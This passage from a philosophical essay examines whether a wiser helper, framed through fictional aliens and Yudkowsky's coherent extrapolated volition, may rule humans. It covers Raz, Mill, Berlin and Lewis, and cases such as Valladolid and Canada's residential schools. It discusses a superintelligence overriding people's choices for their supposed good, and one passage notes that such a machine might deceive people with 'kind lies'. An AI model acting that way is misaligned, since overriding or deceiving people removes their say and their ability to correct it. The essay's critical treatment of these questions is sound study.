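| Grown up farther together | Passes | Unclear |
| Wishes converge | Passes | Fails if humanity could reasonably go either way |
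| Wishes cohere | Passes | Fails if even a minority objects strongly |
| Distance | Short | Medium or long |

People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly without noticing, but a species that can redesign our nerves could presumably give us a painless alarm instead. The larger plan becomes harder to justify if we think for longer, because someone would suggest a switch that lets each adult turn their own pain off and on, which provides most of what the plan promises without forcing anything on people who object. The plan fails outright at convergence because some of our possible futures keep pain and others don't. The helper has to leave both open, and a permanent change closes one of them.

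The Superhappies might answer that they are only stopping something, which CEV allows distant wishes to do. Our wiser descendants may look back on pain as we look back on slavery. Yudkowsky wanted CEV to catch such mistakes, and his examples of customs that might turn out to be crimes include sending children to school. But the aliens could word almost any plan as a prohibition. Yudkowsky judges an action by how much of the future it rules out. Preventing people from burning to death rules out very little, while preventing all pain rules out every future in which anyone can still be hurt, including nearly all the futures we would recognise as human.

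### When the aliens choose the method

If the Superhappies extrapolated their own wishes instead of ours, their plan would probably pass at every step, because nothing suggests that they would mind our pain less if they knew more or thought longer. But this would only confirm what we already knew they wanted. Combining the wishes of both species might not help us much. If there were nine Superhappies for every human and every human objected, each of us would have to feel more than nine times as strongly as each of them to outweigh them.

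A helper that consults only human wishes can still bias the answer through its choice of method. It has to decide what to tell the predicted humans, how long to let them think, and which of their feelings to weaken. Yudkowsky writes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," and he accepts that different reasonable definitions of volition may lead to different final answers, each acceptable by its own standards.

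He measures this influence in bits. Programmers who dislike the first answer may try another definition, but he would allow them only about three attempts. That gives them log₂ 3, or roughly 1.6 bits, of influence over the future. Sixteen attempts would give them 4 bits, and he thinks anyone who needs that many should start over. An alien species whose method involves 20 yes-or-no choices can pick from more than a million versions of it, and could probably find one that predicts we would welcome the end of pain.

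To choose fairly, Yudkowsky suggests asking what advice you would give an AI builder whose values appal you. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are terrified of spoiling the future and wonder what they would tell an atheistic American Jew in their position. Since he would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an, the best they can do is tell him not to trust his present opinions and to consult the whole world. They then have to take the same advice. The Superhappies could try this with the Babyeaters. They would want a Babyeater with a superintelligence to consult the children and the neighbouring species, rather than just follow its own deepest wishes. If so, they should consult us too.

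### What a friend may do

Yudkowsky writes that in everyday life, a helpful human shouldn't extrapolate a friend's volition "beyond the point where the friend would readily agree", because our predictions are too unreliable and we are too fond of meddling in other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Fred's decision should stand. Yudkowsky wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition while Fred protested. Isaiah Berlin was similarly suspicious of rulers who claim to serve people's "real" selves.

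Later in the essay, though, he says that something about the future after superintelligence is guaranteed to horrify us, however good that future is. He compares it to showing Americans of 1800 the America of 2000. The abolitionists might be glad that slavery was gone, but most would recoil from interracial marriage. His guesses about what might shock us include the end of private property and the legalisation of rape, which he later put into *Three Worlds Collide*.

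It is hard to act on both passages at once. People don't readily agree to what horrifies them, so a friend who obeyed the warning could never bring about the kind of future Yudkowsky considers good. He explains that "Genies ain't human, humans ain't genies", and that the two need different precautions. A superintelligence might predict us far better than a friend can, and it needn't have inherited our urge to meddle. A shocking future can also arrive without anyone forcing it on the people it would shock. American society changed in small steps between 1800 and 2000, and nobody who was an adult in 1800 lived to see the result.

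An alien species may be closer to a friend than to a genie. Evolution left the Superhappies with an overwhelming need to relieve other creatures' pain, which is the sort of bias the warning is about. They also misread humans badly at first contact. Until they can show that they predict us reliably and can set that need aside, they have good reason to do only what we would readily agree to. That would allow the switch and relief for the dying, but not the end of all pain.

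### The Last Judge

If even a good future would horrify us, someone still has to be able to tell it from a disaster. Yudkowsky considers appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The Judge could switch the machine off but not steer it, since steering would let one person's tastes shape everybody's future. He isn't sure a Judge would be necessary, and he warns that setting one up safely would be difficult.

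The Judge can't reject a future just because it is horrifying, since a good future would be horrifying too. Suppose that 99 per cent of good futures contain something that would horrify the Judge, and that all bad ones do. If good and bad futures were equally likely to begin with, a horrified Judge should raise the chance of a bad one only from 50 per cent to 1 ÷ 1.99, or about 50.25 per cent.

Yudkowsky imagines the Judge looking at weeping, bereft parents and reading wise philosophical justifications for what has happened to them. He doubts he would get ten such cases right. The parents in *Childhood's End* would look the same to a Judge whether the Overmind was raising their children to a higher existence or destroying them. To tell which, the Judge would need to know what had happened to the children and whether the justifications held up under questioning.

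But a Judge who relies on present-day standards would block moral progress, as a Judge from 1800 might have blocked a future with interracial marriage. A Judge who first learns everything that makes the future seem reasonable would repeat the extrapolation, and could repeat its mistakes. A Judge is therefore most useful against gross failures, such as a future with nobody in it. In harder cases, the verdict would depend heavily on who the Judge was, since Akon and the Confessor would have decided in opposite ways.

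### Older theories of the ideal adviser

Philosophers were appealing to better-informed preferences long before 2004. John Stuart Mill thought we should judge between two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both. In 1986 Peter Railton identified a person's good with what a fully and vividly informed version of them, reasoning without error, would want their actual self to want. In one of his examples, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will be hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

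Connie Rosati named these ideal adviser theories. They define what is good for a person, whereas CEV is supposed to be something a machine could approximate. In the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky compares the problem to programming a computer to play chess. Telling the program to make good moves is no use, but telling it which positions count as wins gives it something to search for, even if it can't search every line of play. Objections to the older theories could still apply to CEV, because if an ideal adviser can't tell us what is good for us, a machine that approximates one is of little use.

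David Sobel raised four objections in 1994. One is that an adviser comparing all the lives someone could lead has to know what each is like from the inside, and Sobel doubts that one person can. Another is that the same person might give different verdicts depending on what they had learned so far, which leaves us with too many advisers. Yudkowsky replies that he had always meant to allow for a range of answers, and he recommends the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model, in which the different advisers bargain in a kind of parliament.

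Sobel also argues that we can't judge some lives without having led them, and that leading one changes how we judge the next. After forty years without pain, someone might find a toothache unbearable, while a person who had climbed mountains for that long might find a painless life dull. Yudkowsky answers that the person who has led a life isn't always its best judge, since a heroin addict thinks heroin is a great idea. He would rather we judged the experiences by our present values. He admits that this creates another difficulty, because the helper must then make us care about our future selves without our taking on all their cravings. The Superhappies would object that our present values unfairly favour the only life we know.

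If the adviser forgot each life before starting the next, earlier lives would not affect how they experienced later ones. But they would have to recover every memory at the end to compare the lives, and Sobel doubts that anyone could do this and still be fit to judge. Yudkowsky thinks the problem disappears if a machine compares models of the lives, because it never has to live or forget them.

Sobel's last worry is that an adviser used to perfection might decide that the ordinary person is better off dead. Yudkowsky blames this on our tendency to feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. An adviser who compares our lives with its own would therefore see only an enormous loss. Correcting for this would make our lives look worth living again. Another commenter says the obvious advice would be to raise the ordinary person to the adviser's level, which is roughly what the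 Superhappies propose.

Rosati's main objection is that a person who could fully appreciate very different lives would need very different traits, and might end up so changed that her advice had no more authority than a stranger's. This is a serious problem for an alien trying to help, because a human who fully understood life as a Superhappy might have become something like one. The aliens could then sincerely report that humans would agree with them if they knew more. The rule about distance offers some protection, because such a remote adviser could usually stop things but not start them.

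The forum post *Against utilitarianism* quotes a passage that raises the separate question of why we should idealise people at all. We read a thermometer in good conditions because there is a real temperature to get right. But many of these theorists think our idealised wishes make things good for us rather than detect a goodness that was already there, so it is less clear why informed wishes should be better than uninformed ones. Fred's case suggests an answer, since he already wants the diamond and better information serves that wish. He also wants to outgrow his hatred. The answer is weaker for changes that nobody has ever wished for, such as becoming able to share another person's thoughts.

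### Would human wishes converge?

Even if each of us has a clear volition, CEV can do little unless many people's volitions agree. Yudkowsky expects knowledge and clearer thinking to remove many disagreements. He also thinks that loving wishes reinforce each other, while hateful ones cancel out. Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so their wishes support each other, but Catholics and Protestants who hate each other in Belfast want opposite things. He allows that he may be wrong, and that there may be nothing humanity wants in this sense.

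The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), calls convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He starts from Yudkowsky's own view that value is fragile, so that if a very powerful agent pursues values that are only slightly wrong, the result may be worthless. Yudkowsky's examples include an agent that doesn't mind boredom and repeats a single perfect experience for ever, and one that puts everyone in experience machines. But some of Carlsmith's friends approve of futures like these. By Yudkowsky's standard, those friends would be as dangerous as an AI that turns the galaxy into paperclips, at least if they still approved on reflection.

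Carlsmith cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the city and then split. Under nearly every theory, we should give to charity and not rob the poor, but taken to extremes, the theories lead to completely different worlds. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. Both would support relief for the dying, but with unlimited power a classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian would empty it of life so that nothing could suffer.

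Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would do far better than a paperclip-maker, and he doesn't conclude that we should treat other people as monsters. He also thinks much of the danger comes from assuming that one agent has total power. People with different values already live together, partly because none of them can impose a whole future on the rest. An alien conquest would remove that safeguard even if the aliens were kind.

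The best reply for CEV is that it doesn't require people to agree about everything. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online article on Yudkowsky's later view, says that nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips while still disagreeing about pizza toppings. The machine should then protect people from being turned into paperclips without interfering in their choice of toppings. In 2004 Yudkowsky also guessed that we would want only "emergency first aid" rather than a machine that makes the best of every galaxy. Carlsmith's utilitarians could accept first aid, since they agree about the emergency. But the less people agree on, the less CEV can justify, and it might justify no more than rescuing us from extinction.

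What people would agree to also depends on how they bargain. In a note added to the article in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection from Thomas Cederborg to one version of Bostrom's parliament. In that version, if the delegates can't agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator. Suppose 1 per cent of people really want everyone else to suffer, and that their rule would be 100 times as bad as anyone else's would be good. For everyone else the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than getting nothing. They would do better to give the 1 per cent all the resources in exchange for a promise not to hurt anyone. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should start from this lottery, and that anyone who might miss the problem, himself included, isn't clever enough to carry out CEV.

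### What critics would use instead

Some recent critics think it is a mistake to look for a shared wish at all. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that CEV assumes moral disagreements come from misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that our best selves would reject. They believe some disagreements are fundamental, and that societies survive through courts, legislatures and shared norms about appropriate behaviour. They follow the philosopher Michael Walzer, who holds that people have the detailed morality of their own culture rather than a common core with local additions.

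In the al-Qaeda story, the terrorists still expect everyone to end up Muslim, and the two sides agree only about how to find out whether that is true. Leibo and colleagues are therefore also wrong to say that the two sides discover they share a single volition. Arbital compares them to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree on the experiment. CEV could also show that humanity wants courts and legislatures. And norms that keep the peace among humans may do little against the Superhappies, who don't need our cooperation. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that people once considered slavery appropriate.

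Others would rely more on what people can say for themselves today. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) proposes a "moral graph", which records which values people judge to be wiser than others. Anyone can inspect the graph, unlike a prediction of what a billion people would decide after fifty years of growth. In Yudkowsky's terms, the graph extrapolates only a short distance, which fits his advice about friends. But if no one alive can see that a practice is wrong, the graph won't reveal it. A defender of CEV would say that the ancient Greeks might have produced a moral graph that favoured glorious deaths in battle.

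*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that AI should follow standards negotiated by everyone affected, rather than treat human preferences as the basic thing to satisfy. CEV discounts many actual preferences, such as Fred's wish to kill Steve, but it still relies on what people would want. In a negotiation, real people have the advantage of taking part and being able to say no. This works less well when one side can ignore the other's refusal, as the humans found when the Superhappies offered them terms.

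Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that extrapolated wishes shouldn't be the final authority either. They would have an AI aim at competence within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and leave most other questions of value to local choice. They point out that a machine following CEV would deceive us if it concluded that our idealised selves approved of kind lies. A rule of honesty would have restrained the Overlords, but not the Superhappies, who never lie and could competently abolish pain after giving full notice. Yudkowsky objects to fixing rights in advance because, he says, if he wrote down ten, he would get at least three wrong. That is a reason to keep the list short, but hardly one to leave out honesty, since we need truthful helpers to find out whether the rest of the list is wrong.

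Human values can also change. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that they don't define a single, unchanging goal, and separates choosing a goal from discovering what people want and keeping up as that changes. CEV allows for change, because it can rewrite itself and is supposed to leave undecided questions open. But a helper would still have to decide which changes count as growing up and which count as damage.

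*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) would let people and communities choose what kind of flourishing an AI should support. It distinguishes guidance that someone has consented to from goals that experts impose. Each adult could then decide about the pain switch, and humanity would not need a common answer. Yudkowsky considered giving everyone their own wish in 2004 but rejected it as a starting point, because a collective procedure can decide to leave everything to individuals, while individuals who already have separate control can't change the rules for everyone. He also worried about infants, who can't yet want to become the adults their parents hope for. A newborn can't operate the switch or consent to having one, so an adult has to decide, and the Superhappies' first objection was to how adults make that decision.

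## Does knowing better give anyone the right to rule?

When a newborn is in pain, an adult has to decide what to do, and nobody calls this tyranny. Suppose an alien species stands in much the same position towards adult humans. It can predict what we would want, has its facts right, takes into account everything we value, and knows what is good for each of us better than we do. It could advise us, but the helper in the stories makes us obey.

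Knowing what someone should do is different from being entitled to make them do it. A dietitian may know exactly what you should eat, but she has no right to throw out the butter in your kitchen. The philosopher David Estlund asks experts who want to govern what makes them the boss, even if they are correct. The aliens' best answer comes from Joseph Raz, who was writing about human governments.

### Raz's case for obeying

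Raz thinks authority exists to serve the people under it. According to his "normal justification thesis", described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), you normally have authority over me if I am likely to act better on the reasons I already have by following your orders than by deciding for myself. Those reasons needn't match what I want or believe. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) explains that Raz treats having a reason to act as a matter of fact, so a man can have a reason to leave a burning house before he knows it is on fire.

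The orders must also rest on reasons that apply to the people receiving them. An order to stay ashore could meet this condition, because the sailor has a reason not to drown, but an order to mine metal for the aliens' ships would not. A valid order replaces the sailor's own judgment. If he obeyed only when he agreed, he would keep making the mistakes that the aliens' knowledge could prevent.

Raz makes an exception for matters where deciding for yourself is more important than deciding well. The aliens have no authority over these matters, however wise they are. On other matters they gain authority case by case, over particular people and subjects. For this reason, Raz doubts that any state has all the authority it claims.

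Even if the aliens have authority, under Raz's thesis they have only the power to create duties. The thesis doesn't settle whether they may use force on people who neglect those duties. If you promise to meet a friend for lunch, you have a duty to turn up, but your friend may not force you to go.

### Roads, hospitals and friends

Raz's theory works best for traffic. Suppose the aliens give us flying cars and set the routes. Every driver has a reason not to crash, no driver can see the whole sky, and hardly anyone cares about choosing for themselves which side to pass on. Raz thinks the ability to coordinate people is a major source of political authority, perhaps the main one. Forcing drivers to comply is also easy to defend, because a driver who ignores the routes endangers everyone else. The aliens could probably claim authority over epidemics and asteroid defence on the same grounds.

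Medicine is a harder case. Suppose a singer needs an operation that would lengthen her life but end her career. An alien weighs her singing as well as the extra years and correctly concludes that she should have the operation, but she still refuses. Stephen Darwall argues against Raz that even if a client would do better financially by following her adviser's instructions, the adviser has no standing to call her to account for ignoring them. Raz could reply that the adviser is only telling her what to do if she wants more money, or that people should decide such things for themselves. Most of us now think of doctors in the same way. They may press the singer to agree, but she decides. The aliens could quarantine her if she had a deadly infectious disease, but they would be doing it to protect her neighbours.

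Decisions about how to live are the hardest to hand over to someone who knows better. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, government psychologists could steer a man called Alf towards better friendships than he would choose, but it is still better for Alf to act on his own flawed understanding. Raz's view of autonomy suggests this is because people partly create what is valuable for them through their commitments. When Alf chooses one friend over another, he acquires reasons to be loyal to her that he didn't have before. So the aliens may know whom Alf would get on with, but part of what will make the friendship good depends on his choosing it.

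A defender of the aliens can point out that loyalty also grows in friendships and marriages that other people arranged. Raz also doesn't list the matters that are ours to decide. If we have to weigh the value of choosing against the harm of choosing badly, a great enough harm could outweigh that value. The aliens might be right to keep Alf away from a friend who is going to murder him, but that wouldn't entitle them to choose the rest of his friends.

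### Must we be able to tell that they know better?

The aliens might know better than we do, but we might have no way to check. Raz wrote that "to exist authorities must be knowable". If he is right, aliens whose superior knowledge we can't confirm have no authority over us yet. They would have to earn it, perhaps by publishing predictions about human lives and letting us check the results.

Kirby finds that other parts of Raz's work imply the opposite, because Raz also wants governments to be able to act on a true view of the good when citizens hold a false one. Kirby argues that Raz has to choose whether people must be able to recognise an authority. If they must, obeying it is a use of their own judgment, like deciding to trust a map. If they needn't, a government can have authority over people who reasonably think it is a fraud. A conqueror needs this second version, which loses much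 of the theory's appeal because obedience no longer leaves our self-reliance intact.

Thomas Christiano offers a more troubling case. George hates the Nazis, who ask him to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he would run it worse than anyone else they could appoint. George best acts on his own reasons by following Nazi orders, so Raz's thesis seems to imply that the Nazis have authority over him. Nathan Adams would add that an authority must be trustworthy and accept responsibility for its power over others. Aliens who sincerely wanted to help might meet those conditions, but showing that we benefit from obeying them would not be enough.

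Another objection is that rulers need a special bond with the people they rule, which an alien fleet lacks. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz considers whether consent or membership of a community could provide that bond. He generally gives consent a small role, arguing that it can make a government legitimate only if that government almost qualifies without it.

A. John Simmons thinks consent matters much more. He imagines a state that annexes its neighbour's territory by force and then governs it justly, and he expects us to feel that its rule is still unjustified. Defenders of good government reply that we feel this way because real annexers bring violence and injustice. The imagined aliens bring neither, so this reply can't explain why we might still object to them. Anna Stilz's view could explain it. She thinks people have an interest in living under institutions that reflect their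 own judgments and priorities, because otherwise much of their life can come to seem hostile and out of their control. She makes an exception for people who reject basic justice, so the Overlords could still overrule the government of apartheid South Africa.

The invented ruler from the beginning can't claim that people consent to its rule by staying on Earth, because it doesn't let them leave. David Hume made a similar point about people too poor to leave their country. He compared them to a man who was carried aboard a ship against his will and can escape the captain's orders only by jumping into the sea.

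### What Mill's principle forbids

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill held that society may use force on an adult only to prevent harm to others. The adult's own good "is not a sufficient warrant", though it is a good reason to argue or plead with him. By this rule, the aliens could try to persuade the sailor not to sail, but they could not force him to stay ashore for his own good.

Under Mill's harm principle, the aliens would have to lift their bans on motorcycles and mountaineering, but they could still end wars. The principle is also a weak defence against the Superhappies, who say they are protecting human children from adults who let them suffer. Mill agrees that people can harm others by failing to act, though he wants society to be much more cautious about using force in such cases.

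Mill bases his principle on utility, meaning the lasting interests of people who can develop, rather than on an abstract right to liberty. He argues that we gain more by letting each other live as we think best than by forcing each other to live as the rest think best. This is plausible when our neighbours would be giving the orders, but may be false when aliens who really do know better would be. Isaiah Berlin reports a further objection to Mill from James Fitzjames Stephen, that independent, truth-loving people seem to grow up at least as often in strict communities, such as Calvinist Scotland, as in tolerant ones.

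According to a summary of his reply to Mill, Gerald Dworkin also doubts that utility can support a nearly absolute ban on paternalism. But he finds a second argument in Mill, that paternalism is incompatible with autonomy and the value of choosing freely. Superior knowledge doesn't answer this argument, because someone who makes your choice for you takes it away even if they choose well. Dworkin still thinks paternalism is sometimes justified. Arneson (1980) reports in *Mill versus Paternalism* that one of Dworkin's grounds is that a restriction may improve someone's ability to lead a rationally ordered life. The aliens could use this to justify banning a drug that destroys the power to choose, but it would hardly justify banning sailing.

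Mill argues separately, in defending free speech, that rulers who silence an opinion because they are sure it is false are assuming that they can't be wrong. He considers the objection that governments also go to war and levy taxes on judgments that could be mistaken. He answers that we may act on an opinion if everyone has been free to attack it and nobody has refuted it, but that we can't be confident in it if we stop people from trying. The invented ruler locks up its critics, so by this standard its confidence is unjustified.

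A defender of the aliens could reply that Mill is describing a being "with human faculties", who can't be sure of being right unless others are free to contradict it, and that alien faculties may be better. If we stipulate that the aliens are infallible, Mill's argument doesn't apply to them, but it still applies to aliens who merely believe they are infallible and to anyone who has to tell the two apart.

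### The man on the bridge

Mill allows one kind of interference that looks paternalistic. If a man is about to step onto a dangerous bridge and there is no time to warn him, we may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a version in which he speaks only Japanese, which we don't speak. Soft paternalists would stop him, but only to make sure he is acting voluntarily and knows about the danger. If he knows and still wants to cross, they let him go, though hard paternalists may keep holding him.

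Joel Feinberg defended the soft view, that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or temporarily, while it checks whether they are acting voluntarily. This is an attractive rule for aliens. Under it, they could hold a sailor for an hour, show him the drowning figures and a reliable forecast, and then return his boat.

But the aliens could also use the soft view to justify controlling everything we do. Compared with them, no human ever makes a well-informed choice, so they might declare all our choices nonvoluntary and stop any they disliked. To prevent this, we have to judge whether a choice is voluntary by what an ordinary adult needs to understand, such as that the bridge may collapse, rather than by everything an alien knows. We may restrain the man at the bridge partly because we can't explain the danger to him, but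 a species that has mastered our languages rarely has that excuse.

The defender's best reply is that some dangers are too strange to explain. If human research into psychic powers threatened to destroy the galaxy, the Overlords might be unable to make us understand why. That could justify stopping the research, but they would then be protecting the galaxy as well as us.

### The "real" self

A more ambitious defender might deny that the aliens are coercing anyone. They might say that the sailor's wiser self wants to stay ashore, so the aliens are only carrying out his wishes when they lock up his boat. Berlin (1958), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, describes how people come to argue this way. They start with the harmless idea of being one's own master, then divide the person into a higher self that should rule and a lower self that should obey. Next, they identify the higher self with reason,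 a church or a nation. Whoever speaks for the higher self can then bully and torture actual people in the name of their own freedom.

Berlin calls this a "monstrous impersonation", because it treats what someone would choose if he were different as what he actually chooses. He accepts that coercing people is sometimes justified for a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue if they were more enlightened. He also allows that forcing someone for their own good may benefit them and widen their freedom. But he objects to the claim that they have therefore chosen it and aren't being forced.

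So Berlin's view still lets the aliens say, "We are forcing you, and it is for your good." But they then have to justify using force, which they could avoid as long as they claimed that our real selves had agreed. Yudkowsky's own warning against going beyond what a friend would readily accept also guards against claiming our agreement in this way.

Berlin also distinguishes who governs me from how much they interfere. A liberal-minded despot could leave people a great deal of freedom, and for most of *Childhood's End* the Overlords do. Someone who objects only to interference would have little to complain about. But Berlin thinks the wish to take part in governing one's own life may be just as deep, and no amount of leniency from the Overlords satisfies that wish.

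### Tyranny with a clear conscience

Lewis wrote in *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment* that no tyranny may be more oppressive than one "sincerely exercised for the good of its victims". He was responding to reformers who wanted to cure criminals rather than punish them because they deserved it. Lewis replied that the cure would still be compulsory and would have no fixed end. A thief who deserves two years in prison goes free after two years, but a patient stays until the experts say he is well. If he protests that this is unjust, the experts can answer that justice is not the issue and cite their figures on recovery.

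Lewis thought a robber baron might be easier to live under than people who torment us for our own good. A baron's cruelty sometimes lets up and his greed may at some point be satisfied, but people who believe they are helping have a clear conscience and don't stop. Baumeister noticed the same persistence in idealists, and it fits Williamson's humanoids, who would never have left Underhill alone.

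Lewis's argument explains why good intentions can make oppression last longer, but it doesn't show that kindly oppression is usually worse. Lewis says only that it "may" be. A robber baron can also do terrible harm, such as starving a province. And a helper with a conscience can be open to moral argument, as the Oankali were when Akin asked them to let some humans live separately. A baron would have considered the same request in terms of what he stood to gain.

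Lewis also objects to the treatment even if it works perfectly. He argues that curing adults against their will of something they don't regard as a disease insults them by classing them with infants and domestic animals.

### Are we the children?

A defender of the aliens can accept the comparison with infants. We make a four-year-old wear a seat belt and go to the dentist, even when she objects, because we understand the danger and she doesn't. Mill leaves children out of his principle, and nearly everyone agrees with him. If the aliens' understanding exceeds ours by as much as ours exceeds a four-year-old's, the defender can argue that they are justified in overruling us too.

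A gap in knowledge, however large, can't by itself give anyone the right to rule. The gap in medical knowledge between a brilliant doctor and an ordinary patient may be much wider than the gap between a father and his fifteen-year-old daughter, but the doctor doesn't gain a parent's authority over the patient. We rule small children because they don't yet understand ordinary choices well enough to run their own lives. Most adults do, even if someone else is far cleverer.

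The defender may answer that the aliens' arrival changes which choices are ordinary. A medieval farmer who ran his own life well would be helpless on a motorway, and adult humans might be just as helpless among alien weapons and drugs. This is a good argument for controlling the weapons and drugs, at least until we learn to handle them, but a poor one for controlling our marriages or sailing boats.

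Parents are also supposed to prepare their children to manage without them. A father holds his daughter's hand near traffic until she learns to cross by herself, whereas the humanoids never plan for anyone to grow up. And a parent's authority doesn't pass to whoever would do the job better. If it did, a gifted teacher would be entitled to take children from mediocre parents.

### The debate at Valladolid

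Human conquerors have used the comparison with children for centuries. In 1550 Charles V, the king of Spain, halted new conquests in the Americas and asked a panel of theologians and jurists whether they were just. The panel met at Valladolid that year and in 1551. It heard Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a scholar who had translated Aristotle and never been to the Americas, and Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican friar who had spent decades there and had once lived off the forced labour of Indigenous people himself.

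Sepúlveda argued that the Indigenous peoples were barbarians who should by nature obey wiser people, as children obey adults. He also argued that Spain should punish their idolatry, that conquest would make it easier to preach to them, and that Spain had to save the innocent people they sacrificed to their gods. The last argument doesn't depend on paternalism, because it is about protecting one person from another. It is also his best argument, and Yudkowsky's human crew use it when they want to invade the Babyeaters.

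Las Casas replied that peoples with cities, laws and skilled crafts were capable of governing themselves. He didn't deny that there could be a duty to rescue victims of sacrifice, but he thought it lapsed when a war would kill more innocent people than it saved. He claimed that the Spaniards had sacrificed more people to their greed in a single year than the Indigenous peoples had sacrificed to their gods in a hundred. He thought that people who sacrificed humans were making an understandable mistake, because they were offering what they valued most to what they took to be God. In his view, they had no reason to change their religion on the word of armed strangers who were robbing them.

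Las Casas never doubted that Christianity was true or that the people he defended would be better off as Christians. He considered faith the most important thing in anyone's life, but he still denied that Christians had the right to spread theirs by force. His argument against conversion by conquest therefore doesn't depend on the conquerors being wrong about what is good.

The panel issued no collective verdict, and both men claimed to have won. No Indigenous person spoke. Earlier in the century, Spanish law had required conquerors to read out a demand for submission before they attacked. They often read it in Spanish to people who didn't understand the language. Under its terms, listeners who refused were to blame for any deaths that followed. So a conqueror could record that he had consulted people without learning what they thought.

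### Mill's exception

Mill, who worked for the East India Company for 35 years, excluded from his principle both children and "backward states of society", which he compared to people under age. He wrote that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aimed at their improvement and actually achieved it. Until people could improve through free and equal discussion, he argued, they could only obey an Akbar or a Charlemagne, if they were lucky enough to find one.

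An alien governor could use this passage, almost unchanged, to argue that humanity is under age, that the governor wants to improve us, and that our liberty can wait. But we pass Mill's own test, which requires only that we can discuss things with the aliens and change our minds when they give us good reasons.

The people of India could do this too, and had been arguing about religion, law and government for thousands of years. Mill's exception went wrong because it let the ruler decide whether the ruled were ready for discussion. A despot who refuses to discuss anything with his subjects won't learn that they are good at it. Mill had written that human judgment deserves trust only while the means of correcting it are close at hand, and his exception removed those means where a foreign power most needed them.

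### The residential schools

From the nineteenth century, Canada sent Indigenous children to residential schools, most of them run by churches. The Government of Canada estimates that officials took about 150,000 children from their families and forced them to attend. Prime Minister John A. Macdonald defended the policy to parliament in 1883. He said that a child at a school on a reserve still lived among "savages", and that children should be taken as far as possible from their parents' influence to learn the habits of white men. In 1920 Duncan Campbell Scott, the official in charge of Indian affairs, told a parliamentary committee that he wanted to continue until every Indian in Canada had been absorbed into the rest of society.

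The Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada's *Honouring the Truth, Reconciling for the Future* (2015) judged the residential schools "an education system in name only for much of its existence". It found that Canada separated the children from their parents mainly to break their link to their culture and identity. It called the wider policy, of which the schools were a central part, "cultural genocide".

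Many children died. The national memorial register listed 4,037 of them in 2019, according to the University of Manitoba's *4,037 Indigenous children listed in Memorial Register* (2019). In September 2025 the National Centre for Truth and Reconciliation added another 1,143 verified names, and is still looking for more. Tuberculosis spread easily in the crowded buildings. In 1907 Peter Bryce, a government medical officer, reported that nearly a quarter of the 1,537 pupils on record at a group of schools had died.

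Some of the missionaries and teachers probably did believe they were saving children from poverty and damnation. It is much harder to believe that the government was sincere. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada lists ending the treaties among the central goals of the government's policy, and the government would have no treaties to honour if Indigenous peoples no longer existed as distinct peoples. A sincere helper keeps helping when it becomes expensive. After Bryce's report, the government had clear evidence that the schools were killing pupils, and it rejected his main proposals, partly because of the cost. By that test, the government looks more like the pretender than the helper, though it employed some people who were sincere.

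Some parents hid their children and others petitioned officials, but the law gave them few ways to make anyone listen, so a minister in Ottawa could go for years without having to answer a bereaved parent. From 1920 the government could compel their children to attend. From 1927 to 1951 it was a crime to raise money for an Indigenous land claim without the government's permission. Until 1960 most First Nations people couldn't vote in federal elections unless they gave up their legal status as Indians. Schools didn't normally tell families how a child had died or send the body home, according to the online article *Canadian Indian residential school gravesites*.

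### What if the conquerors had been right?

Sepúlveda and Scott were wrong about the people they wanted to rule, but we are assuming that the aliens are right about us. So we can't reject alien rule just because earlier conquerors were mistaken.

The Spaniards had better ships and guns, and the Canadian government had better-equipped hospitals, but both wrongly treated an advantage in some things as an advantage in everything, including how to live. Clarke's readers may make the same mistake about the Overlords, since the novel shows that they are good at engineering long before it shows whether they understand what is good for a child. Raz's piecemeal approach helps to prevent this mistake because, under it, knowing more about engines gives someone no authority over families.

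People under alien rule would also be unable to tell whether the aliens really knew better. They could judge the aliens only by their behavior, as parents who lost their children to a school had to judge their government. Those parents couldn't have told a government that was right about their good from one that was merely certain, but they could see whether it answered questions and whether it changed course when children died.

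Most people would say that a residential school wrongs families if officials take the children by force and forbid them to speak the only language their grandparents know. They would say so even of a school without the faults that horrify us most, where the buildings were warm, the teachers were kind, nobody died, and the children learned more than they would have at home.

A defender of the aliens could fairly reply that the school's planners didn't really know better, because they had left out the value of a language and of growing up with one's parents. But this reply makes the aliens' case harder to make, because aliens who leave nothing out must also count the harm of losing one's children or one's say in how to live. They might find that force is justified to stop an epidemic or a war, but almost never to stop a family from bringing up its own children.

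## If people are changed until they are glad of it, were they wronged?

A ruler that takes children from their families has to face the parents' objections. If it could alter the parents until they were glad, nobody would be left to object, and it could cite their gratitude as proof that it had been right. Something like this happens to almost everyone on Earth in Vince Gilligan's television series *Pluribus*, whose first season ran on Apple TV in late 2025.

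### The Joining

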